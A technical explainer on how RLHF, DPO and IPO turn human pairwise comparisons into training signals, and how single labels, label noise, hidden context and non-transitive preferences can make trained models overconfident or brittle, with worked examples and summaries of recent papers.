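# Overconfidence and Brittleness in RLHF and DPO under Noisy, Incomplete and Context-Dependent Human Feedback

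## How a human comparison becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second network to score responses, then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same choices without the separate scoring network. Both methods are useful when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, for example how warm it should sound, how much it should explain or when the model should refuse. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. OpenAI first trained the model on example answers, then trained the scoring network on comparisons for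 some 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO could replace the last two steps with one.

The people who make the choices get some of them wrong. They disagree with one another, answer differently when the wording of the question changes, and often cannot see everything that matters. Training usually keeps one fixed label per pair and discards everything else about the judgement. The trained model may then be more confident about what people want than the evidence justifies, and its behaviour may become unstable.

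Leading laboratories still use human comparisons in late 2026, as one of several inputs to training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks and describes the later stages of training as aimed at the values in the company's written constitution. Google (2026) lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data in the EU training summary for its Gemini 3 Pro family, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers user interactions, synthetic data from the company's own models, and material created by vendors and professionals. It does not mention preference comparisons, but they could fall under more than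 one of these categories. OpenAI's safety overview for the same model attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning.

Models are now also trained on two signals other than human feedback. In AI feedback, a language model judges the responses, sometimes against written principles or a checklist made for the particular prompt. With automatically checkable rewards, a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or code runs. Lambert points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more systematically biased. The mathematics of learning from comparisons is the same for both kinds of label.

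### On the annotator's screen

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A contains the steps, an explanation of why cold water works better than hot, and a warning about wool. Response B contains only the steps, in three lines. The annotator, who has read a long document of instructions, marks a preference between them on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that forces a choice because it has no midpoint.

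Most of that detail disappears before training. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary preference label, which records that this person chose A over B for this prompt. "Slightly better" and "much better" therefore produce the same label. Some interfaces also collect notes or a rating of the whole conversation, but the standard training loss uses only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

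The label "chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the one alternative on the screen. Both may have been wrong, or nearly the same. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once offered him for comparison, so close in content that any preference between them would carry little information. He adds that researchers have hardly studied how small changes to the interface affect people's answers.

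### From a label to a score

The preference probability is the chance that a person drawn from the relevant group, asked once, prefers the first response to the second. Nobody observes this probability directly. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines it similarly, as an average over people, and treats each label as one random draw from it. If seven people in ten would pick the longer answer about the wine stain, the preference probability is 0.7, and the label has a 70% chance of favoring that answer.

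RLHF and DPO both connect this probability to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A over B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Conversely, a probability p corresponds to a score difference of log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

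The assumption still restricts which preferences the model can represent, because it scores all the responses to a prompt on a single scale. If seven in ten people prefer A to B and seven in ten prefer B to C, the score differences add up, and the model implies that 84 per cent prefer A to C. No set of scores can fit a group in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The reward model is the network that produces the scores. Developers usually build it from the language model itself, as it stands after training on example answers, by adding a layer that outputs one number. For each label they compute a logistic loss:

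loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 when the margin is 0, 0.13 when the margin is 2 in favor of the response the annotator chose, and 2.13 when the margin is 2 in favor of the other response. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the dataset.

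Certainty about preferences enters RLHF and DPO through the data. The methods themselves do not assume fixed, deterministic preferences, although accounts of them sometimes say they do. The Bradley–Terry model gives every finite margin a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so it can represent any degree of uncertainty. If preferences follow this model, the fitted probabilities converge on the true ones as the dataset grows, as Azar and colleagues note.

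Ten annotators who split 7 to 3 over the wine-stain answers make the point. Put all ten labels into training and, for a margin m in favour of A, the average loss is

−0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m)

which reaches its minimum where σ(m) = 0.7. The best margin is therefore log(7/3), about 0.85, and a reward model that reaches it is exactly as divided as the annotators. Now suppose the developer pays for one annotator per pair, as is usual, and she picks A. The loss is just −log σ(m). It is 0.36 at a margin of 0.85, 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It never stops falling, so no finite margin is best. The three people who would have picked B have left no trace in the data.

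Having only one label per pair does less harm when the data contains many similar pairs. If the network treats a thousand such pairs as identical, about 700 of the labels will favor one kind of response and 300 the other, and the fitted margin will still settle near 0.85. This averaging stops working if the network fits each pair separately.

Recording a majority vote as a single label distorts the signal even when data are unlimited. With a preference probability of 0.7, the majority of three annotators favours A about 78 per cent of the time, so training on such votes pulls the margin to 1.29 instead of 0.85. As more people vote, the recorded labels come closer to unanimity, although the group is as divided as before. Collecting extra votes but discarding the count can therefore leave the reward model with a worse estimate of the split than using one random annotator per pair.

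### From a score to a changed model

Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the language model. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, and it helps to think of it as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the same model before preference training. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, the RLHF objective is

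maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π₀)

The first term is the average score of responses y that the policy generates. The second is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, the average of log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ) over those same responses, which equals zero when the policy has not moved from π₀. The number β sets how strongly the penalty counts. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and an unpenalised policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

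In practice a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation samples responses, scores each one, subtracts β times the log-ratio, and shifts the weights towards responses with a higher total. The objective also has an exact solution on paper:

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Z(x) is the sum that makes the results add up to one. It runs over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate, but it drops out when one compares two responses:

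π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · exp( margin / β )

With the correct margin of 0.85 from the ten annotators, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by 7/3. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 4,800. The policy then gives answer A almost every time, although the reward model correctly predicts that three people in ten prefer B. The objective rewards a high average score, and a policy scores higher by nearly always giving the favourite than by giving each answer in proportion to its supporters.

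The same exponential applies to errors in the margin. The reward model trained on three-person votes had a margin of 1.29. The excess in that margin would raise the odds by a factor of about 1.6 at β = 1 and about 83 at β = 0.1.

### How DPO skips the reward model

The derivation of DPO starts from the exact solution and turns it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ) + β log Z(x)

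So any policy that is optimal for some reward function reveals that reward function, apart from the awkward last term. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone and is the same for A and B. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, and in the difference the term cancels. What remains is an expression for the preference probability that contains no separate reward model, only the policy and its reference. Putting it into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

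loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

The expression inside the outer brackets is again a margin, now computed from the policy's own probabilities. It measures how much more the log-probability of the chosen response has risen since the start of training than that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this substitution can express every reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such shifts affect neither the preferences nor the best policy, so the substitution loses no generality.

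Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update depends on σ(−margin), the probability that the policy currently assigns to the opposite choice. The ten annotators' labels cancel out at a margin of 0.85 in favour of A. The seven labels for A each raise the margin with weight 0.3, and the three for B each lower it with weight 0.7, so both sides total 2.1. Without the three labels for B, the labels for A would keep increasing the margin.

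Azar and colleagues note that, in theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policies when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model minimises its loss. Real reward models often fall short of that minimum, and the two methods can then give different results from the same labels. They also train on different responses. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs that annotators have already compared. RLHF keeps generating new responses during training, and the reward model has to score them, including ones unlike any the annotators saw.

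### Overconfidence and brittleness

In preference training, a predicted preference probability q is overconfident when it is further from one half than the real probability p. A reward model that predicts 0.95 for the wine-stain pair is overconfident even though it gives the more popular answer the higher probability. The same definition applies to DPO, where q is computed from the policy's probabilities. A chatbot that gives a wrong date with complete assurance has a different fault, which concerns its stated certainty about facts, and measuring one is of little use for estimating the other.

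Brittleness means that a small change in the labels, the context or the strength of optimisation (β and the length of training) causes a large change in behaviour. One source is the factor exp(margin / β), because at a low β a modest shift in the margin can switch the policy from one answer to another.

Overconfidence and brittleness can occur separately. If β is small, the policy can be brittle even when the reward model's probabilities are exactly right. An overconfident reward model may do little harm if β is large enough to keep the policy near its reference. Blaming fixed labels for bad behaviour therefore requires evidence both that the labels inflated the margin and that the inflated margin caused the behaviour.

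Over-optimisation is related to both but distinct from them. It occurs when further training raises the learned score while true quality falls. This can happen only if the score is wrong for some outputs the policy can produce, and too much confidence in the right answer does not guarantee that.

### Five kinds of imperfect feedback

A 7 to 3 split can arise in different ways, and the labels look the same in each case. The three who chose B may have been careless. A label error is a label that contradicts what the annotator would choose on careful reflection. For example, someone comparing two recipes might pick the better-looking one without noticing that it gives no oven temperature, then change her mind when asked to look again. A majority vote is a sensible way to correct such errors, provided that most people judge the pair correctly and don't all make the same mistake.

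People may disagree even when each judges carefully and correctly by their own standards. One reader wants a three-line answer about a wine stain because the shirt is soaking in the sink, while another likes to know why cold water works. A majority label then corrects no mistake and removes the minority's view from the data. So the same statistical fix can be right for one dataset and wrong for another with the same rate of conflicting labels.

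Hidden context is anything that affects the choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator is or which goal the instructions set. If you ask passers-by which of two routes to the station is better, those with heavy suitcases will choose the one with the lift. If the record contains only the two routes, their answers look like noise or stubbornness. Hidden context often explains why people's choices disagree, and more detailed data could supply it. Some disagreement may remain even then, because two people in identical circumstances with the same instructions may still want different things.

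A constructed preference is a judgement that a person forms while answering, so it depends on how the question is worded. Someone with no summer plans may choose a mountain trek when asked which holiday sounds more exciting, but a beach holiday when asked which she would be less likely to regret. Neither answer is a mistake, but neither reports an opinion she already held, so the preference probability is fully defined only for a particular wording and layout of the question. Collecting more labels with the same wording only makes the estimate for that wording more precise.

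Missing coverage concerns the pairs that nobody was asked to judge. Coverage is the extent to which the comparisons represent the range of responses the policy might give. A café that has asked its customers only about cakes may know their taste in cakes exactly, but not whether they would eat the soup. Similarly, even if every label is careful, unanimous and complete in its context, the reward model will still score responses far outside the set of comparisons. Those scores are extrapolations, but they are used in the objective in the same way as any other score.

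## Why one label per pair pushes training towards certainty

When only one annotator has judged a pair, the training loss keeps falling as long as the margin grows. Azar and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty, which should keep the policy near its reference, therefore stops having any effect, however large its coefficient β is.

They start from an objective broad enough to cover both RLHF and DPO. It averages some increasing function Ψ of the chance that a person prefers the policy's response y to a comparison response y′:

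maximise E[ Ψ( P(y over y′) ) ] − β · KL(π, π₀)

If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log( q / (1 − q) ), and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average equals the score of y minus a constant. The objective then has the same solution as RLHF and DPO, so both methods in effect maximise average log-odds.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward margin between two responses equals the log-odds that one is preferred to the other. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the preference from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to them, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%, and at 100% they are infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(margin / β), so an infinite margin gives the losing response zero probability at every β.

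Few real preferences are unanimous, but with one label per pair, the recorded preference is always 0% or 100%. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% because the data contain only a few votes. Three independent votes on such a pair all agree 52% of the time, and five all agree 33% of the time. A single vote comes from the minority one time in five, and the optimal policy then favours the less popular response with certainty.

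Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* against treating a single vote as a unanimous preference. An infinite margin is correct if everybody prefers A, but a developer who has only one vote for A needs more votes to establish that. They add that most preference datasets have a single rater or publish only the aggregated choice, so a developer who downloads one often cannot tell whether a label reflects one person's vote or everybody's preference.

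### Two responses from an even start

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses 50% of the time, and 80% of people prefer the first. If training uses that 80% figure, the optimal policy under both RLHF and DPO favours the first response by odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1, the policy gives the first response 80% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. At β = 10, it does so only 53% of the time, because the stronger penalty for departing from the reference policy keeps it close to 50%.

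If one label for the first response replaces the 80%, the odds of 4 become infinite, and so does any positive power of them. DPO's optimum therefore gives the first response 100% whether β is 1, 10 or 1,000. RLHF would reach the same result if its reward model fully minimised the loss on that label.

### Replacing log-odds with the win rate

Azar and colleagues propose to choose a Ψ that cannot go to infinity. The simplest choice is Ψ(q) = q, which gives identity preference optimisation (IPO). The policy then maximises its average win rate, still minus the KL penalty. Write w(A) for the chance that a person prefers A to a response drawn from the comparison source. The best policy satisfies

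log( π(A) / π(B) ) − log( π₀(A) / π₀(B) ) = ( w(A) − w(B) ) / β

The left side is the DPO margin divided by β. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the right side cannot exceed 1/β.

A developer could fit this equation by least squares if anyone could observe win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that the raw label can take their place: 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B, divided by β. A single label is a poor estimate of the difference in win rates, but the errors cancel on average, provided that both responses in each pair come independently from the same source. Each comparison enters the loss twice. Read as a win for the chosen response, it has the target 1/β, and read as a loss for the rejected one, it has the target 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between them, so up to constants the loss becomes

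loss = ( margin/β − 1/(2β) )²

IPO therefore pulls the margin of a singly labelled pair towards 0.5 and pushes it back down if it goes higher. If the two responses start out equally likely, the chosen one ends up with a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 62% at β = 1. With the true 80% in place of the single label, the target margin would be 0.3 and the probability 57%. The table gives the probability of the better response at three values of β, assuming the single label favours it.

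| β | RLHF or DPO, 80% known | DPO, one label | IPO, 80% known | IPO, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 57% | 62% |
| 10 | 53% | 100% | 51% | 51% |

IPO limits how far one label can move the policy. Its result from one label stays close to its result from full information, and β works as intended. But IPO captures no more than DPO about how people divide. At β = 1, it gives 62% for a single label whether the true share is 55% or 100%.

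### Three labels and a flipped vote

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a problem with three possible responses and no prompt. Each response had its own adjustable parameter, the starting policy was uniform, and the data consisted of three labels: a over b, b over c, and a over c. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO converged on giving a all the probability at every β they tried. IPO stayed near the uniform policy when β was large. For these three labels, its calculated optimum at β = 1 is 45% for a, 32% for b and 23% for c.

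Three labels like these are weak evidence. If people voted by tossing coins, six of the eight possible outcomes would still form a consistent ranking, and DPO's optimum would give the top response 100% each time. The other two outcomes are cycles, such as a over b, b over c and c over a. In a cycle the best scores are all equal, and DPO leaves the policy at its reference. If the votes rank a over b over c, reversing the one between a and c creates a cycle and moves DPO's optimum from 100% for a to 33% for each response. The same reversal moves IPO's optimum for a from 45% to 33%. This is a clear example of brittleness, although the system has only three numbers and a language model has billions.

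The best scores stay finite only when the labels contradict one another enough. A response that always beats every rival gets all the probability, and one that never wins gets none. Azar and colleagues expect the second case to be far more common in real data. The range of possible responses is huge and the dataset is small, so many responses appear only once and lose.

### What keeps real margins finite

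This analysis describes the exact minimum of the loss, but real training stops well short of it. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be more robust than DPO because practitioners regularise reward models, which keeps the scores finite even where the exact minimum would require infinite ones. With finite scores, β again affects the trained policy. If the reward model's margin is 3 and the policy starts with equal probability on both responses, the chosen response ends up with 95% of the pair's probability at β = 1 and 57% at β = 10.

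The protection is only partial, because a margin of 3 is still more than twice the correct margin of 1.39 for an 80% preference, and at β = 0.1 it makes the policy almost certain. The explanation is also based on common practice rather than a test, since the experiments compared DPO with IPO and did not include RLHF.

DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, but other things slow its push towards certainty. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compare how the losses behave once the margin is large. DPO's logistic loss keeps raising the margin, but with an ever smaller gradient. Under plain gradient descent, if a pair has its own parameters, each further unit of margin takes nearly three times as many steps as the last. Stopping early therefore leaves a finite margin, which allows the penalty to work. Capping the scores has a similar effect, as does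 label smoothing, which trains on targets such as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.

Shared parameters also reduce the push towards certainty, because the network averages over similar pairs with conflicting labels. Tang and colleagues observe that preferences in practice are almost never deterministic, and that the logistic loss is reasonably well behaved in that case.

Their experiments support this. They trained models to summarise text with six different losses, including those of DPO and IPO, and used an 11-billion-parameter model as the judge of true quality. For each loss they varied β and checked the policy every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its reference, which is over-optimisation. All six losses peaked at about the same win rate and distance from the reference. The squared loss of IPO did best at a β of around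 1, and the logistic loss of DPO at around 10. With DPO, the policy drifted far and got worse at β = 0.01, while β = 100 kept it so close to the reference that it could hardly improve. β clearly mattered in runs of this length, regardless of what would happen in the limit of infinite training.

Tang and colleagues also found a weakness that DPO and IPO share. RLHF measures the policy's distance from the reference policy on responses that the policy generates itself, whereas the offline losses restrain the policy only on the responses in the dataset. The two distances move together while the policy is near its reference, but less closely at small β, once the policy has moved away. Keeping every labelled pair's margin modest therefore does not guarantee that the policy as a whole stays close to the reference.

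### Models that misrank their own training pairs

If DPO reached its optimum on data with one label per pair, every chosen response would be more probable than its rejected partner. Chen and colleagues checked this on openly available models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. For a dataset with known vote shares, they also computed the accuracy that perfect optimisation would achieve. The median over a range of β was 98%, while Zephyr ranked 54% of pairs correctly after an adjustment for length. The 98% figure is somewhat inflated because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near-certain.

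They then trained several models with DPO and tracked individual pairs. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs had flipped to the correct order by the time the loss on held-out data reached its minimum. Until then, the loss fell mostly because margins grew on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that, when the model was overfitting.

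This is good evidence that ordinary DPO training does not drive the policy to certainty on each pair. It is much weaker evidence about overconfidence, because ranking accuracy depends only on which response is more probable, while the margin measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses from their starting value under the reference policy. Those starting odds can be extreme, since the probability of a long text is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

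*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-odds between the chosen and rejected responses had a standard deviation of about 47 across pairs. If a pair starts with log-odds of 47 in favour of the rejected response and β = 0.1, an accurate margin for an 80% preference moves the log-odds by about 14, so the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Correcting the ranking would require a margin of 4.7, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 99%. A model that predicts people's preferences accurately can therefore rank many pairs wrongly, and correcting those rankings can require overconfidence.

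Early stopping helps only if developers can tell when to stop. Chen and colleagues found that the win rate of the model's own answers rose together with ranking accuracy early in DPO training. As the model moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still going down at that point, so a developer who watched only that loss would have trained for too long. Chen and colleagues suggest that pushing the margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. Their experiment does not separate the effect of margins inflated by single labels from other effects of moving far from the reference policy.

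### When DPO and RLHF agree

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under broader conditions than the original derivation suggests. Azar and colleagues prove that this holds even when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the reward model's loss has a finite minimum. Every reward function corresponds to a policy whose DPO loss equals the reward function's loss, so the reward function that minimises the reward loss corresponds to the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Tang and colleagues extend the result to other losses, including IPO's, provided that the reward model trains on the same loss.

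The finite-minimum condition most often fails because each pair has only one label. No finite margin then minimises the loss, so RLHF and DPO both keep increasing the margin, and their results depend on when each run stops.

The proofs also assume that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which no real network can do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what may go wrong when this assumption fails. In its example, three responses a, b and c have true scores of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter θ and gives a, b and c probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise the probability of a only by lowering that of b. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between a and c. People prefer a, so DPO increases θ, which lowers the probability of b, the best response. At β = 10, the policy moves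 from an even split to about 37% for a and 30% for b, and its average true score drops from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have decreased θ, as would DPO if most of the comparisons had been between a and b.

This example has unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so unanimity is not the cause. Sharing parameters can keep margins small, but it can also push them in the wrong direction, depending on which pairs the developer collected.

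Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence of DPO and RLHF also requires that the reference policy not favour rejected responses so strongly that RLHF's best policy would still prefer them. This condition failed for 45.5% of pairs in their test, but it probably does not mark a real difference between the methods. They acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whether or not the condition holds. The gap appears because they compare DPO on one label per pair, where the best margin is infinite, with RLHF on true scores, which are finite. A reward model trained on the same labels would also have an infinite best margin. The condition does predict whether RLHF's best policy will rank a pair as people do.

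Their experiments with deliberately degraded reference policies are more informative. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then applied DPO to the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the answers with a baseline, DPO's length-adjusted win rate was between 15% and 17%. Their own variant, which requires an extra margin on every pair, reached 24% to 28%. An extra margin makes fitted preference probabilities more extreme, so in this setting greater confidence accompanied better answers.

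### When no set of scores fits

Overconfidence can also arise from accurate and plentiful data if people's preferences do not fit on one scale. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training then finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

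Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. The ranking is clear, but a reward model that matched the first two figures would have to predict 84% for the third. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the closest fit is 64%, 64% and 76%. The model is then overconfident about A over C and underconfident about the other two pairs. If the developer never collects comparisons of A with C, the model's prediction for that pair rises to 84%.

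Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this misfit by summing the log-odds round the triangle, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. The sum is always zero under the Bradley–Terry model, but it is 0.85 in the example. They square the sum and average it over random triples of responses to get a measure called triangle-curl. Under some conditions, triangle-curl sets a lower bound on DPO's excess loss that holds however large the network is. One condition is that preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, where the best margin would be infinite. Their bound for finite datasets relies on capped scores. The theory therefore describes DPO's behaviour with divided opinions fairly well, but mostly excludes the unbounded margin by assumption.

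Some datasets produce unbounded margins by construction. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, such as a strong model that writes every chosen response and a weak one that writes every rejected response. The best score for a response is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. If only the strong model could have written a response, its score is infinite. The training signal is then as extreme as one from a unanimous vote, even though nobody voted on the responses.

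### What IPO gives up

IPO treats a close call and an obvious choice alike if each has one label. Suppose one answer about a medicine gives the correct dose, another gives a dangerous dose, and the two start out equally likely. At β = 1, IPO's optimum still gives the dangerous answer 38% of their combined probability. Reducing β to 0.17 lowers this to 5%, but it also gives 95% to the winner of every other singly labelled pair that starts out even, including pairs where a second annotator might have disagreed. The developer has to choose one level of trust for all labels. More votes per pair, or a network that averages over many similar pairs, would let the target vary between pairs.

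A response's win rate also depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose 80% still prefer the first response in the earlier pair to the second, but nine in ten comparison responses are so poor that everyone prefers either of the pair to them. Both responses then win almost every comparison, and the difference between their win rates shrinks from 0.3 to 0.03. At β = 1, IPO's preference for the first falls from 57% to 51%, even though people's preferences between the two are unchanged. The margin under the Bradley–Terry model would stay the same.

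Benchmark results show no clear winner. In a second summarisation test, with a language model as judge, Tang and colleagues found the losses generally on a par and β more important than the choice between them. Yang and colleagues report a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.4% for IPO and 25.1% for DPO. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, where it answered 31.7% correctly with IPO and 27.1% with DPO. These tests measure the quality of answers and do not compare fitted preference probabilities with real vote shares, so a higher score is not evidence that a method is less overconfident.

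## How much random labelling error harms training

The trouble so far has come from labels that correctly record what one person chose. Annotators also make mistakes, and the simplest model of a mistake is a random flip: each label reverses with probability ε, whatever the prompt and responses contain. If the preference probability for A over B is p, the chance that the recorded label favours A is

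(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If each label is flipped with probability ε, the recorded preference moves closer to an even split, and its distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. For example, if 80% of people prefer A and ε is 0.2, 68% of the labels favour A. While ε is below ½, most labels still favour the response that most people prefer. At ε = ½ the labels carry no information, and above ½ most labels favour the response that fewer people prefer.

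More data can make up for the weaker signal. Chance variation in the average of n similar labels falls as 1/√n, so n must grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)² to keep the signal equally clear. That means about 1.6 times as many labels at ε = 0.1, 6 times at 0.3, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45.

Random label flips make a model less confident if it averages over many similar pairs. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the best margin for an 80% preference drops from 1.39 to 0.75, and the best margin for a unanimous preference drops from infinity to 1.39, so the flips work like label smoothing. But if the network fits each pair separately, a flipped label pushes that pair's margin towards infinity in favour of the wrong response.

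The risk of memorising flipped labels grows during training. At a margin of zero, correct and flipped labels produce equal and opposite gradients, so if a fraction ε of labels is flipped, the average update is 1 − 2ε times the clean one. At a margin of 3, a correct label has a gradient weight of 0.05 and a flipped one has a weight of 0.95. With ε = 0.2, flipped labels then contribute more than 80% of the total weight. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *PORT* that flipped labels increasingly dominate the gradient late in training, when DPO tends to memorise them.

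### An early measurement

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the harm from labelling noise on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They then used a 770-million-parameter model to write eight responses to each prompt and grouped these at random into four pairs.

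They then mislabelled the pairs in three ways: flipping labels at random, drawing each label from Bradley–Terry probabilities with an adjustable temperature, and adding Gaussian noise to the two scores before comparing them. They tuned each method to error rates between 5% and 50% and trained the smaller model with DPO at β = 0.5. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the large reward model scored the trained model's answer above the original model's.

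When the error rate was below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above one half, but did harm at 50%. This steeper drop is consistent with the data requirement above, which rises sharply near ε = ½. The paper's headline figure, a 30-point loss for ten points of noise, therefore applies only as the error rate approaches 50%, where the labels become useless.

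At the same error rate, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. Zhu and colleagues found the same in 2026. With 40% noise, DPO's win rate was 53.4% under random flips and 53.5% under Bradley–Terry noise.

Two standard forms of regularisation failed. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly hurt performance. A higher β generally did not help and sometimes made performance worse. Gao and colleagues connect this to Azar and colleagues' argument that the KL penalty loses its effect, but a penalty without effect could not have made the results worse. A simpler explanation is that a higher β weakens a signal that the flips have already weakened. For the 80% preference and a policy that starts out equally likely to give either response, the best policy at β = 0.5 gives the preferred response 94% of the time with clean labels and 82% with ε = 0.2.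 Raising β to 1 lowers the 82% to 68%.

Gao and colleagues also tried filtering the data, keeping only pairs whose scores from the large reward model were far enough apart. This improved results for the second and third kinds of noise, whose errors fall mostly on pairs with similar scores, even though the best threshold removed more than half the data. It did not help with random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The filter also relied on the same model that defined the correct labels, and developers working with real annotators have no such model.

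### Im and Li's bound

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved that under certain conditions the error stays close to zero up to a high rate of noise. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method with the loss max(0, 1 − margin). It also covers two models of noise. One is the random flip. In the other, the label favours the truly better response with probability

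σ( (r\*(better) − r\*(worse)) / ω )

where r\* is the true score. A larger ω brings every label closer to a coin toss. Im and Li convert ω into an equivalent error rate and obtain nearly the same result.

The setting is much simpler than real dialogue. Each response is a single token, and there are two classes of prompt, one for each preferred token. The network represents a prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions, where the two classes form two clusters. The number γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and 2φ is the angle between their centres. Let R be the share of new prompts on which the trained model's margin has the wrong sign. With N labels, it holds with high probability that

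R ≤ c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) ), provided that ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ) / γ) · √(log N / N)

Here c is a constant, while C depends on the clusters and the length of training. Because the noise rate ε appears only in the condition, the guaranteed error is the same at every noise rate below the threshold, which approaches ½ as N grows. With loosely packed clusters, the theorem requires far more labels, and the number required grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). Near ε = ½, the expected error rises almost linearly to ½.

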